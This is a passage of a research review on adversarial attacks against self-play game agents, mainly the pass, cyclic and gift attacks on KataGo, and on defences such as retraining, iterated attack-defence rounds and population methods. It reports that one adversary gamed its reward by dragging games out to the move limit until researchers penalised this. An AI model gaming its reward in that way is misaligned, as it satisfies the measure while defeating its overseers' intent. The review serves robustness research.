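Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, and $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest difference between the two players' rewards in a single step. A tiny update therefore cannot remove much of a weakness, although an adversary might have to train again to exploit it. The guarantee has little practical force because, with $\gamma = 0.99$, the value that Gleave and colleagues used, the limit is larger than any possible loss unless $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.0003.

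### Retraining the victim

The natural defence is to train the victim against the adversary that beat it. When Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner this way in You Shall Not Pass, the adversary's win rate dropped to about 10%, but the runner no longer played well against the normal blocker. Retraining against both opponents worked better, but the normal blocker still won 57% of games, compared with a little under half before any retraining.

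Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack. New adversaries, trained against the retrained runners, won at least as often as the first one had, and they beat the original runner too. These adversaries still lay on the ground, but they tripped the runner instead of confusing it from a distance. The researchers found this mildly encouraging, because the retrained runner seemed to have lost the stranger of its two weaknesses. They proposed retraining against a large and growing pool of adversaries, but did not test this.

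Later studies found that retraining does not have to harm ordinary play. After Guo and colleagues retrained their StarCraft victim on a mixture of opponents, its win rate against a regular agent rose from 46% to 83%. But how well a retrained victim resisted an adversary depended heavily on which adversary it had trained against. A StarCraft victim retrained against the older kind of adversary avoided defeat in 87% of games against that adversary, but in only 4% against the newer kind. Similarly, Bui and colleagues found that a Kick and Defend victim retrained against the older kind won 31% of games against their strongest adversary, compared with 91% for a victim retrained against the strongest adversary itself.

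That last figure overstates the victim's robustness, because the victim faced the opponent it had just trained against. Neither comparison tested the retrained victim against a new adversary trained to beat it, which is the test that Gleave and colleagues' retrained runners failed. A developer who tests a retrained agent only against known adversaries could easily conclude that it is no longer vulnerable.

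### Searching for a football team's blind spots

Training an adversary usually reveals one way to beat an agent, but a developer would want to know of many. In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) looked for many weaknesses at once in TiZero, an agent for 11-a-side simulated football. TiZero had trained for 45 days on a large computing cluster and outperformed earlier methods by a wide margin. The work also forms a chapter of Samvelyan's doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024).

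The researchers did not train an opponent. They searched over starting positions for the ball and the 20 outfield players, and compared TiZero with 51 reference teams: 48 saved versions from its own training and three simple scripted bots. For a starting position $\theta$ and a reference team $\pi_R$, the score was

$$V^\theta(\pi_R, \pi_T) - V^\theta(\pi_T, \pi_T)$$

where $\pi_T$ is TiZero and $V^\theta$ is 1 if the first team scores, −1 if the second does and 0 if neither does. A positive score means that the reference team did better against TiZero than TiZero did against itself from the same position. This is a lower bound on how far TiZero fell short of the best possible play.

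The search divided the pitch into 160 cells according to where the ball started, and kept the highest-scoring position for each cell and reference team. It repeatedly picked a stored position, moved the players and ball slightly at random, and kept the new version if it scored higher. TiZero was stronger than the reference teams on random positions. After the search, a nominally weaker team did better than TiZero in about 90% of the stored positions, and scored against it within 128 steps in about 70% (a full match lasts 3,000). Each score was the average of only four attempts, and the search kept the highest, so luck probably inflated some of them.

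In the videos, TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside, shot from narrow angles when a better position was available, and sometimes kicked the ball into its own goal. Its players always sprinted and tried to block opponents instead of tackling them, so an attacker who walked with the ball could get past three defenders.

These weaknesses differ in how useful they would be to an opponent. A rival team could walk with the ball in any match, but it could not place all 20 players where the search had put them, and the study does not show how often such positions arise in normal play. The search is therefore better for helping developers find faults than for measuring how much an adversary could gain.

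*When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) makes the much stronger assumption that the attacker controls the environment and can delete the victim's legal moves before the victim chooses. In the largest of several small poker games, this raised the victim's average loss from 0.09 to 3.00 per hand. Because the attacker changes the game itself, this loss does not measure what another player could gain within the rules.

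### How good the victims were

None of these studies compared its victims with people. A runner that falls over when it sees someone lying on the ground is plainly worse than a person at running past them, and a competent human footballer knows the offside rule. The robot contests were also simple. Each had a single short task and an opponent whose joint positions could be described with a few dozen numbers, and adversaries could practise for millions of steps with little computing power. StarCraft II and 11-a-side football are far more complex, but they are still games with fixed rules and a clear winner.

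The experiments show that self-play can leave serious weaknesses that a modest amount of training will find, but they do not show whether greater skill would remove them. The spinning-top picture suggests it might, since cycles became rarer among stronger players. Gleave and colleagues' comparison of humanoids and ants suggests it might not, because more capable agents usually have to take in more of the world, which gives an adversary more to manipulate. Testing this required a victim already better than any human, which researchers found in Go.

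## Attacks on superhuman Go programs

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. Adjacent stones of the same colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures it and takes its stones off the board. The game ends when both players pass in a row, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

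KataGo, which the programmer David Wu introduced in 2019, plays Go far better than any person. Wang and colleagues attacked it because they expected a program this strong to be an unusually hard target. Self-play should also have removed the easy exploits already. If an adversary could beat KataGo anyway, many other systems were probably vulnerable too.

### How KataGo chooses a move

Given a board position, KataGo's neural network has two main outputs, a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Programmers often call the parts that produce these the policy network and the value network, although in KataGo they share most of their layers. If KataGo follows the policy network without looking ahead, it plays about as well as a weak professional.

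Its superhuman strength comes from Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each step starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that is not there yet, which the network then evaluates. On KataGo's own turns, the search follows the move $c$ with the highest value of

$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\, p(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{N-1}}{1+n(c)}$$

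Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average evaluation of the positions examined so far after move $c$, and $p(c)$ is the policy network's probability for that move. $N$ is the number of positions examined from this point in the tree onwards, $n(c)$ is the number of those that follow move $c$, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The first term favours moves with high average evaluations. The second favours moves that the policy network rates highly but the search has barely explored. On the opponent's turns, the search applies the same formula from the opponent's perspective, so it models the opponent as choosing well too. When the search ends, KataGo is most likely to play the move it has explored most.

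Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo becomes superhuman at about 128 visits (positions examined before a move). At 512 visits, they estimate that its rating is more than 600 points above the top human player's, which implies that it would win about 97% of games against that player.

KataGo learns through self-play. Its policy network learns to imitate the moves the search chooses, and its value network learns to predict who will win. The improved networks then help the next search choose better moves. Wang and colleagues mainly attacked the strongest reliably rated network at the time, which had taken at least 15,881 V100 GPU-days to train.

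### Training against a frozen copy

Wang and colleagues kept KataGo's general design but replaced self-play with games between the adversary and a frozen KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own turns, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not to imitate it.

In ordinary search, a program models its opponent as a copy of itself, which is correct in self-play but wrong against a different player. The adversary's search instead drew KataGo's moves from KataGo's own policy network, which requires gray-box access. This let the adversary find plans that a sound opponent would refute but KataGo would not. The policy network predicts KataGo's moves accurately only when KataGo plays without search. A second version of the method ran KataGo's full search on each of KataGo's turns, but it was too slow to use when KataGo used many visits.

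An untrained adversary that plays only a superhuman opponent loses every game, so it may learn as little as Timbers and colleagues' chess adversary did. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by starting with weaker versions of KataGo, whose whole training history is public, and switching to a stronger version whenever the adversary won often enough. In the longer of their two main training runs, they then increased how much search KataGo used.

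### Passing too early

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the latest KataGo network playing without search. Its training took about 20 GPU-days, or 0.13% of what KataGo's training used.

The adversary won without playing good Go. It secured one corner and left scattered stones across the rest of the board, which KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended with the adversary ahead. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. After its last move, KataGo predicted an average win of about 134 points, when it was one move away from losing by 86.

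The researchers scored games under a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, a standard for computer Go, in which an area does not count for a player while certain enemy stones remain in it. People normally agree at the end of a game that hopeless stones are dead and remove them before counting. A discussion post, *adversarial policies beat professional level go ais*, objected that KataGo was playing by human rules and would have won under them, though its author later added that the situation was less clear-cut.

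Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo receives the rules as input, had trained on these rules more than on any other set, and was running with its options for human-style passing turned off. It therefore lost under the rules it was set up to use. The early pass was a real but narrow mistake, because the adversary would have gained nothing from it if people had scored the game in the usual way.

A simple script could also exploit the weakness. It placed stones at random near the edge of the board and won 45% of its games when KataGo played black without search. An older KataGo network lost every game to an opponent that played random legal moves. When KataGo searched with 8 visits, the trained adversary's win rate fell to 15%, or to 88% if the adversary modelled KataGo's search exactly. From 32 visits, the adversary could no longer exploit KataGo.

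The researchers then wrote a patch that stopped KataGo from passing while it still had useful moves to make. Against the patched version the adversary lost all 1,000 games. FAR AI, the research organisation where several of the researchers worked, says on its page *Pass attack* that they wrote the patch to force the next adversary to find a different attack.

The patch introduced a new weakness because it kept KataGo from passing in seki, standoffs in which whoever moves first loses stones. One adversary learned to set up these standoffs and consistently beat the patched program, although it lost to the unpatched version.

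### The cyclic attack

Training the main adversary against the patched KataGo took 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of the compute used to train KataGo itself. Most of that went to computing KataGo's replies, because the later training games used a lot of search. The adversary trained on about a million games, compared with 57 million for KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's training compute, won 94% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

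The table gives the finished adversary's results against the original, unpatched KataGo. The adversary itself used only 600 visits per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games played | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The results at 4,096 visits were similar against the patched version, at 95.7%, so the adversary was not just exploiting the patch. The last figure is based on only 50 games, so the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 57% and 84%.

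This adversary wins by capturing a cyclic group, which is a group whose stones connect in a closed loop. The loop usually surrounds some of the adversary's own stones. The adversary captures it like any other group, by filling its last liberty.

In FAR AI's *Game analysis*, Kellin Pelrine, a team member and strong amateur player, annotates a typical game. The adversary opens badly, and by the ninth move KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 90%. Later, KataGo's stones form a ring around a small group that looks dead, while the adversary slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo did not find a move to save the ring, though according to Wang and colleagues, someone who had played Go for only a few months might have. In such games, KataGo typically predicts a win with more than 99% confidence until shortly before the ring is captured, often until the move before.

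### Why KataGo misjudges a ring of stones

David Wu explained the likely cause in a reply to *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a blog post about the attack. KataGo's convolutional network processes the board in layers, and in each layer a point receives information mainly from the points next to it. To count the liberties of a large group, the network probably has to pass running totals from stone to stone over many layers.

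This works if the group branches like a tree, because each total reaches a given stone by only one route. In a ring, a total can travel all the way around and be added again. A ring with 6 liberties might then appear to have 12 or 18, enough that the group would seem safe to ignore.

A correct method would need to keep track of which stones it had already counted, which is harder for a network to learn. The network would also rarely need such a method, because large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games, by Wu's estimate. Wu was more than 70% confident that this account was broadly right.

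Some evidence supports him. He reports that breaking the ring usually corrects KataGo's evaluation, even when the rest of the fight stays the same. Wang and colleagues made similar edits, in some cases by changing the colour of a single stone, and compared the network's internal activity before and after. The largest differences were in a few parts of one layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. Members of a Go forum noticed in *Potential rank inflation on OGS* that KataGo sometimes misjudged the adversary's rings too, which suggests that it fails to evaluate rings in general and is not simply overconfident about its own stones.

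The convolutional design is probably not the whole cause. According to FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers later trained a Go program based on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, and it was still vulnerable to the cyclic attack. Both designs could have this weakness because cyclic positions are rare in self-play.

### How much protection search gives

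Unlimited search would find the right move in any position, so enough search might remove the weakness. Wang and colleagues tested this on ten positions, each of which was KataGo's last chance to win a game it had lost to an earlier adversary. KataGo chose the wrong move in all ten at its original 1,600 visits, but chose correctly in eight at 500,000 visits.

But an adversary that trains against a searching victim can adjust. In games against KataGo at ten million visits, the decisive mistake came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in games against a victim that searched less, so KataGo had to search further ahead to detect the threat. Even with a billion visits, KataGo still chose a losing move in all five positions tested from games it had lost at one million.

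Such searches are also impractical, because ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a fast home computer. To finish the games in a reasonable time, the researchers ran 1,024 parallel search threads, which tends to make a given number of visits less effective.

Lower levels of search may protect KataGo less than the win rates imply. The adversary normally predicted KataGo's moves as if KataGo did not search, so its predictions got worse as KataGo searched more. An older adversary won all its test games when it modelled KataGo's search exactly, but fewer with the normal method, which takes less compute. Some of the benefit of search therefore came from making this particular adversary's predictions worse, and an adversary that predicted KataGo's moves more accurately could remove that part of the benefit.

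### A champion that loses to beginners

Games against people confirmed that neither adversary is a strong player. Tony Wang, a Go novice on the research team, played both adversaries and won every reported game. He beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The team also let the public play the cyclic adversary on KGS, an online Go server, for a month. After more than 2,300 games, its rank was about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

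Amateurs beat the adversary that beats KataGo. No single rating can describe this cycle, because ratings rely on the assumption that a player who beats stronger opponents will also beat weaker ones. Wang and colleagues had to make the same assumption when they estimated KataGo's strength from chains of results between programs, but their conclusion that KataGo is superhuman does not depend on the exact numbers. ELF OpenGo, an earlier program, won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals, and later versions of KataGo are stronger than ELF OpenGo.

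FAR AI's *Human games* acknowledges that the test was imperfect because the adversary chose its moves assuming that its human opponent would play like KataGo. An adversary with an accurate model of the person might have done better, but the researchers doubt that it would have won many more games, since the adversary they tested often struggled even against other versions of KataGo.

### Transfer to other programs and to people

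The attacks worked unevenly against other versions of KataGo. As the passing adversary trained against the latest network, its win rate against an older and weaker one fell to about 22%. The cyclic adversary did well against that older network but poorly against one from very early in KataGo's training. Pelrine's analysis suggests that the early network avoided the trap without recognizing it. It made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to protect it. An upgrade can therefore stop an attack without removing the underlying weakness, and a stronger version can be more vulnerable to a given attack than a weaker one.

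Wang and colleagues also tested the cyclic adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program. Tony Wang, whom the adversary could not beat, calculated in the discussion below *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that someone who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked player would rank in the top 250.

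The adversary was also at a disadvantage in these games because it predicted both opponents' moves as if the programs were KataGo. David Wu examined test positions by hand and found that Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third program, MiniGo, all badly misjudged rings. These programs seem to share the weakness, and the adversary's win rates were probably low because it had not trained to exploit it in them.

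People could also use the attack. Pelrine studied the adversary's games, then won 14 of 15 games on KGS against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo unconnected to the team and the strongest bot on the server at the time. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reports that he had no computer help while playing. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would almost never leave a human professional losing to anyone. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each as well. Other players have since used cyclic attacks to beat several programs, including ELF OpenGo and FineArt.

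Readers of the blog post disagreed about who deserved the credit. One argued that the real winner was the computer that had found the strategy. The post's author compared this to using a computer to prepare for a chess match, where nobody credits the computer with the win. The question matters less to the owner of a deployed agent than the fact that a skilled person could exploit the weakness without any computing power, once years of processor time had gone into finding it.

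This partly answers the objection that the attack needed gray-box access. Pelrine did not need JBXKata005's weights, its network's outputs or many practice games, but he relied on a weakness that the adversary had found with gray-box access to KataGo, a close relative. Keeping a program private may therefore offer little protection if a similar one is freely available. But the experiments do not show that anyone could have found the weakness just by playing against a private program. Wang and colleagues suggest that an adversary might first learn to imitate its victim, as the one built by Bui and colleagues did, but they expect this to take far more data in Go than in the robot contests.

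Professionals and enthusiasts had played and studied with KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before their work. Wide use is therefore poor evidence that an agent lacks a particular kind of flaw when its users are not looking for one.

### Earlier attacks on AlphaZero-style programs

KataGo's design is based on AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi through self-play. In 2020, the first version of *Approximate Exploitability* reported an adversary that beat a Go program trained in the same way. The adversary succeeded no matter how much the program searched, but the exploit took longer to find when the program searched more.

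That exploit also depended on scoring. The program passed at the end of a game that it would have won under human conventions but lost under the computer scoring rules. Its network had confidently predicted a win. The search sometimes found that the position was bad, in one case lowering the estimated value to 0.23, but it had already explored passing so much that the program passed anyway. The researchers suspect that the network saw such boards only at the start of its training and later forgot that they led to a loss.

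In the final paper, Timbers and colleagues compared two Go programs whose value networks were trained differently. The stronger program won about 77% of the games between them. But as with the poker programs, the better competitor did worse against adversaries trained to beat it. They won roughly 40% of their games against the stronger program and 20% against the weaker, though other adversaries might win more often against either program.

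When Timbers and colleagues trained the adversary against gradually increasing amounts of search, its win rate rose to around 90%. Wang and colleagues interpret the same results as a 90% win rate against a program without search and 65% against one using 800 visits. The program is private, so they could not measure its strength directly, but they estimated that at 800 visits it was somewhere between the level of a top-300 player and slightly superhuman. The later attack on KataGo showed that a clearly superhuman program could also be beaten, since KataGo was stronger than any human by a wide margin.

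### Whether Go programs are unusual

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Some of the programs' known weaknesses involve judgements that depend on distant parts of a large board. One is the ladder, in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board. Whether the group escapes can depend on a single stone on the far side. Go programs struggled with ladders until Wu gave KataGo separate code to work them out. The cyclic weakness also depends on board size, since the adversary won only on boards of at least 12 by 12.

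Go programs can also fail at tasks that require many correct moves in a row. Wang and colleagues built a position by hand in which Black can always win by following a simple rule. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the time, apparently because a single mistake loses the game.

There is little evidence that programs for other games are safer. The chess program that withstood Timbers and colleagues' adversary was much weaker than the stronger levels of Stockfish, a leading chess program. The adversary's failure therefore does not show that chess is safer than Go, or that a superhuman chess program would resist a better adversary.

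Rings of stones were rare in KataGo's training, so misjudging them had little effect on its training results, but an opponent could create them on purpose. The same circumstances can arise outside Go. KataGo's developers tried the obvious remedy in December 2022, when they began adding these cyclic positions to its training, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that new cyclic adversaries could still beat the retrained program.

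## Attempts to defend Go programs

KataGo trains by playing against itself, so its developers can add more rings to its training by starting some of those games from positions that already contain one. They began in December 2022 with hand-written positions modelled on the cyclic adversary's games. At first only 0.08% of self-play games started this way. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found more kinds of ring that KataGo misjudged.

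The retrained program needed several hundred million more training steps before the original adversary's win rate fell sharply, but it eventually stopped losing to it entirely. Wang and colleagues then trained the same adversary further against a KataGo network from May 2023. Its win rate at 4,096 visits recovered to 47%, about half its win rate against the undefended program.

In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tom Tseng and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the first attack, targeted the strongest KataGo network of December 2023, which had by then trained on rings for a year. One new cyclic adversary won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. Another adversary, which started from an early version of the original that had not yet discovered rings, found a different weakness.

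This second adversary uses what the researchers call the gift attack. KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones, apparently because KataGo predicts that it can capture one back. But Go's superko rule forbids any move that recreates an earlier board position, and the adversary arranges the stones so that the rule blocks the recapture. This brings one of the adversary's dead groups back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its input marks the moves the rule forbids. The adversary won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, although this network is already superhuman at 64.

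Partway through training, the gift adversary began dragging games out to the move limit, where the software scored an unfinished board. This strategy was much less useful than the one it eventually learned, but at one point 59% of its games ended this way. It stopped only after the researchers counted such games as worse than an ordinary defeat.

In February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from both new adversaries to the training data. By May the cyclic adversary's win rate had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 of its test games. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic adversary, which won 75% of games against the May network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. They started from the adversary that Wang's team had retrained in 2023 and trained it for 293 more GPU-days, about 0.7% of the compute used to train the May network.

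### What robustness could mean

Beating known adversaries is a low standard. Tseng and colleagues propose three stricter ones, which they also intend for other kinds of agent.

A program is *human-robust* if a person of ordinary skill could not consistently and intentionally do much better by taking over some of its decisions. An imaginary observer who knows how the game will go chooses when the person steps in, but the person chooses the moves without that knowledge. The word "intentionally" excludes lucky habits. For instance, some beginners waste moves capturing stones that are already dead, which can happen to spoil an attack. None of the defended Go programs is human-robust, because an amateur could defeat most of the cyclic attacks by capturing the adversary's small group inside the ring before the adversary captures the ring.

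*Training-compute robustness* is the cost of training a successful adversary. For a victim $\pi_\nu$, it is

$$R_p(\pi_\nu) = \min \{\, C(\pi_\alpha) : \Pr[\pi_\alpha \text{ beats } \pi_\nu] \ge 1-p \,\}$$

where $C(\pi_\alpha)$ is the compute needed to train adversary $\pi_\alpha$, which may use no more compute per move than the victim. With $p = 0.5$, for example, the adversary has to win at least half its games. An experiment can only put an upper limit on this cost, because somebody may find a cheaper way to train an adversary. The victim's own training compute is always one such limit, since an identical program would win half the games. An attacker who has the victim's weights can simply copy them, so for $p = 0.5$ the cost is then zero.

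*Inference-compute robustness* is the rate at which a program's results improve when it searches more. The researchers compared this with how quickly a program improves against a copy of itself with a fixed search budget. Every defended program needed a larger increase in search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat its own copy.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers want a program that plays ordinary Go well, and they spend only a small part of its training on rings. Tseng and colleagues tried a defence that put robustness first. They took the 2022 network that the original adversary had beaten, trained it against that adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved network, and repeated the cycle nine times. During each defence stage, the network played 18% of its games against a frozen adversary and the rest against itself to preserve its general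 skill.

Each victim soon beat the adversary it had trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. It also beat the earlier adversaries, whose games were still in its training data. But the victims rarely reached 100%, even though the adversaries play very poor Go. The defence made the program a little weaker in ordinary play. The 2022 network won 66% of games against the final victim when both used 4,096 visits, but the final victim was still far stronger than any human.

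The researchers first tested that victim against one more adversary from the same series, which won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. An outside attacker would not normally have trained against every earlier version of the victim, so the researchers also trained two adversaries against only the finished program. These won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, but 4% and 5% at 4,096.

The defence did make the program harder to attack. The original adversary's strategy had quickly carried over to higher levels of search against the undefended network, but the two new adversaries' strategies did not. Although the new adversaries used 600 visits to the program's 512, their wins were still genuine exploits. The weaker adversary won 13% of games without any search, and the stronger one did as well with 64 visits as with 600.

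How much protection the program had gained is less clear. Progress had stalled by the time the researchers stopped training, but the original adversary had also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found its winning strategy. The 42% result also shows that the program had a weakness at high levels of search that both fresh adversaries had missed. If the researchers had tested only with those two, they might have concluded that 4,096 visits made the program fairly safe.

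### A transformer network

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer and trained the new program from scratch by self-play. They estimate that it plays as well as the best humans at 32,768 visits and better than them at 65,536. It won two of three games against professionals.

The original adversary, which had never played the new program before, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

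The researchers also tracked the weakness during the transformer's training. It appeared early and showed no sign of fading, and the program became more vulnerable to the original adversary as it became stronger. A small convolutional program trained for comparison became vulnerable at a lower level of skill, so transformers may have a slight advantage. But the adversary trained against the transformer also beat the convolutional program, so it exploited a weakness that both designs shared.

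### What attack and defence cost

The table gives the main results for all three defences. The last column compares the compute used to train the adversary, including the earlier versions it started from, with the compute used to train the victim.

| Defended program | Adversary | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's compute as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
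| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Same cyclic adversary | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Same cyclic adversary | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Last in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Last in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
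| Nine rounds | First fresh adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds | First fresh adversary | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Nine rounds | Second fresh adversary | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Second fresh adversary | 4,096 | 5% | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Attacking the transformer appears to take a lot of compute relative to training it, mainly because training took only 563 GPU-days. The original cyclic adversary had already taken 2,223 GPU-days to train, and adapting it to the transformer took another 409.

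The adversaries' win rates against successive KataGo networks at 4,096 visits rise from 47% to 75%. This does not mean that the defence was making KataGo worse, because each figure comes from a different adversary and some training runs went better than others. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network also won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for its predecessor, after much less additional training. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the predecessor had happened to settle on a narrow version of the attack that was hard to improve.

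Defending against a known attack took much less compute than finding a new one. Over the nine rounds, the defence stages took 282 GPU-days in total and the attack stages took 5,114, about 18 times as many. A developer who wants to fix weaknesses before opponents use them has to do both the attack and defence stages. An attacker needs only one attack that works, and can save compute by starting from a published adversary. A human expert also reproduced several of these attacks against the defended programs.

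### Disagreement about the cause

David Wu, who attributed the weakness to double-counted liberties, defended his account in the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. He pointed out that KataGo can solve other life-and-death problems in which a group has liberties inside it, but consistently fails when there is a large ring.

Some readers took this as a reason to blame convolutional networks. At least one of them changed their mind after the transformer result, but noted in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of their work, that the attack on the transformer looked different from the earlier ones. KataGo's network was also not purely local. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that one of his first improvements was to let the network combine information from the whole board within a single layer.

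The adversary also beat the transformer on 13-by-13 boards, and Tseng and colleagues built a ring on an 11-by-11 board that it misjudged. This is evidence against the idea that the transformer, with 16 layers, was too shallow to follow a long ring, because it should then have coped better on small boards. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would solve the problem.

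The best evidence that network design matters comes from Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. Their network, ResTNet, alternates convolutional and transformer layers. They compared a ten-block version with a purely convolutional network of the same number of blocks. Each network played 30 games from each of 24 positions in which the original adversary had already drawn KataGo into forming a ring. The adversary's attack succeeded in 70% of games against the convolutional network and 24% against ResTNet.

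This is a large improvement, but the adversary had trained to beat KataGo and had never trained against ResTNet. Retraining KataGo reduced the same adversary's win rate to zero, but a retrained adversary then beat the new version. Nobody has yet trained an adversary against ResTNet, so its defense may also fail against one.

Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a more likely cause. A program that plays only against an equal that reasons the same way may gain little from exploring unusual positions. It can settle on a method of judging groups that works in its own games but fails badly on rings. Kong, Ram and Yu, in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, found that self-play alone left a similar gap between strong and perfect play in Connect Four and Chomp, two much simpler games where they could compare every move with the exact answer. Adding the correct moves to the training helped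 in both games. The program then matched the exact solution throughout its test games on one Chomp board, but it still made mistakes in Connect Four.

However, Ju and colleagues' experiment suggests that self-play is not essential to the weakness. Both of their Go networks learned from a million games between strong human players, and the attack still usually worked against the convolutional one. Large rings are presumably rare in human games too, so the lack of examples may matter more than who played the games.

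A rule of thumb that Wu describes in the Go Magic interview may help explain why a network needs so many examples. The rule concerns eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group alive. If the opponent holds at least two of the four corners around an eye, the eye is usually false and gives no protection. In a shape called the two-headed dragon, a group loops back on itself and has two eyes that look false by this rule but keep it alive. This often surprises people, but they understand it once somebody explains it. A network seems to need examples of many separate variations, and for cases in between, it falls back on what it learned from ordinary groups.

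The number of variations is enormous, because rings differ in size, eyes and liberties, and several groups can be fighting at once. Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of positions it used to misjudge, but that the underlying problem is "still unsolved". The nine-round experiment fits his account. Every adversary used a ring, often with a different kind of group inside it, and each victim had to learn the new version afresh, although an amateur would have recognised it as the same trick.

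These explanations are compatible. Self-play and human games may both contain too few rings, and both kinds of network may generalise poorly from the few there are. If so, adding positions by hand will stop only particular attacks, and a lasting solution will need either far more varied training or a network that learns the general idea.

### Populations and equilibrium methods

One way to make training more varied is to replace the single opponent of self-play with a population of opponents. The learner then has to do well against many different policies, including old ones it might otherwise forget how to beat.

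Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) systematically builds such a population. It keeps a list of policies and plays them against each other to estimate how each does against the rest. It then calculates an equilibrium mixture of the policies on the list, trains a best response to that mixture, adds the new policy to the list and repeats the process.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how this avoids the endless cycle of simple self-play. Suppose the list contains only rock. The best response is paper, so paper joins the list. With only those two options, the equilibrium is always to play paper, and the best response to that is scissors, which joins the list too. The equilibrium is now to play each of the three a third of the time. No policy can gain against that mixture, so the process stops.

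The method's guarantee depends on finding a true best response at each step. In Go, the weakness would remain unless one of those steps found something like the cyclic attack. The nine-round experiment resembles a crude version of PSRO, though it trained one victim on accumulated games instead of calculating a mixture. Its attack stages took an average of 568 GPU-days each, which gives some idea of the compute needed for many more rounds.

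A second family of methods changes the rewards during training so that the players settle down instead of chasing each other around a cycle. DeepNash, a program for the hidden-information board game Stratego, uses a method of this kind. When the players choose actions $a_i$ and $a_{-i}$, player $i$ receives

$$u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) - \eta \log \frac{\pi_i(a_i)}{\rho_i(a_i)} + \eta \log \frac{\pi_{-i}(a_{-i})}{\rho_{-i}(a_{-i})}$$

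where $\pi$ is each player's current policy, $\rho$ is a reference policy, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the adjustment. A player loses reward for choosing an action more often than its reference policy would, and gains when the opponent does so. The game therefore remains zero-sum, but rushing towards whatever beat the opponent last time becomes less profitable. Once training settles, the resulting policies become the new references and the process starts again. In theory, the successive policies approach an equilibrium of the original game.

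There is some evidence that population training makes victims harder to exploit, but it comes from much simpler settings than Go. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022), Czempin and Gleave found that, in two simulated environments, new adversaries needed more training to beat victims that had learned against a population. However, Rudolph and colleagues used exact calculations in five large games and found no advantage for specialised methods over simpler ones. DeepNash shows that equilibrium methods can run on a game as large as Stratego, whose game tree is $10^{175}$ times the size of Go's according to Tseng and colleagues. This does not show how DeepNash would fare against an adversary trained specifically to beat it.

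Tseng and colleagues suggest both approaches for Go but tested neither. They also suggest finding more efficient ways to generate attacks, so that a victim could train against many more of them. Another option is to keep updating the victim while an adversary learns to exploit it.

None of these methods would provide a guarantee for a full-sized Go board. A proof of optimal play would, but Wu told Go Magic that the largest board anyone has rigorously solved is 5 by 5, or possibly 5 by 6. He thinks a proof even for 7 by 7 is probably beyond current computers. KataGo's analysis of such boards is very strong, but it relies on the program's own evaluations and is not a proof.

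### KataGo since May 2024

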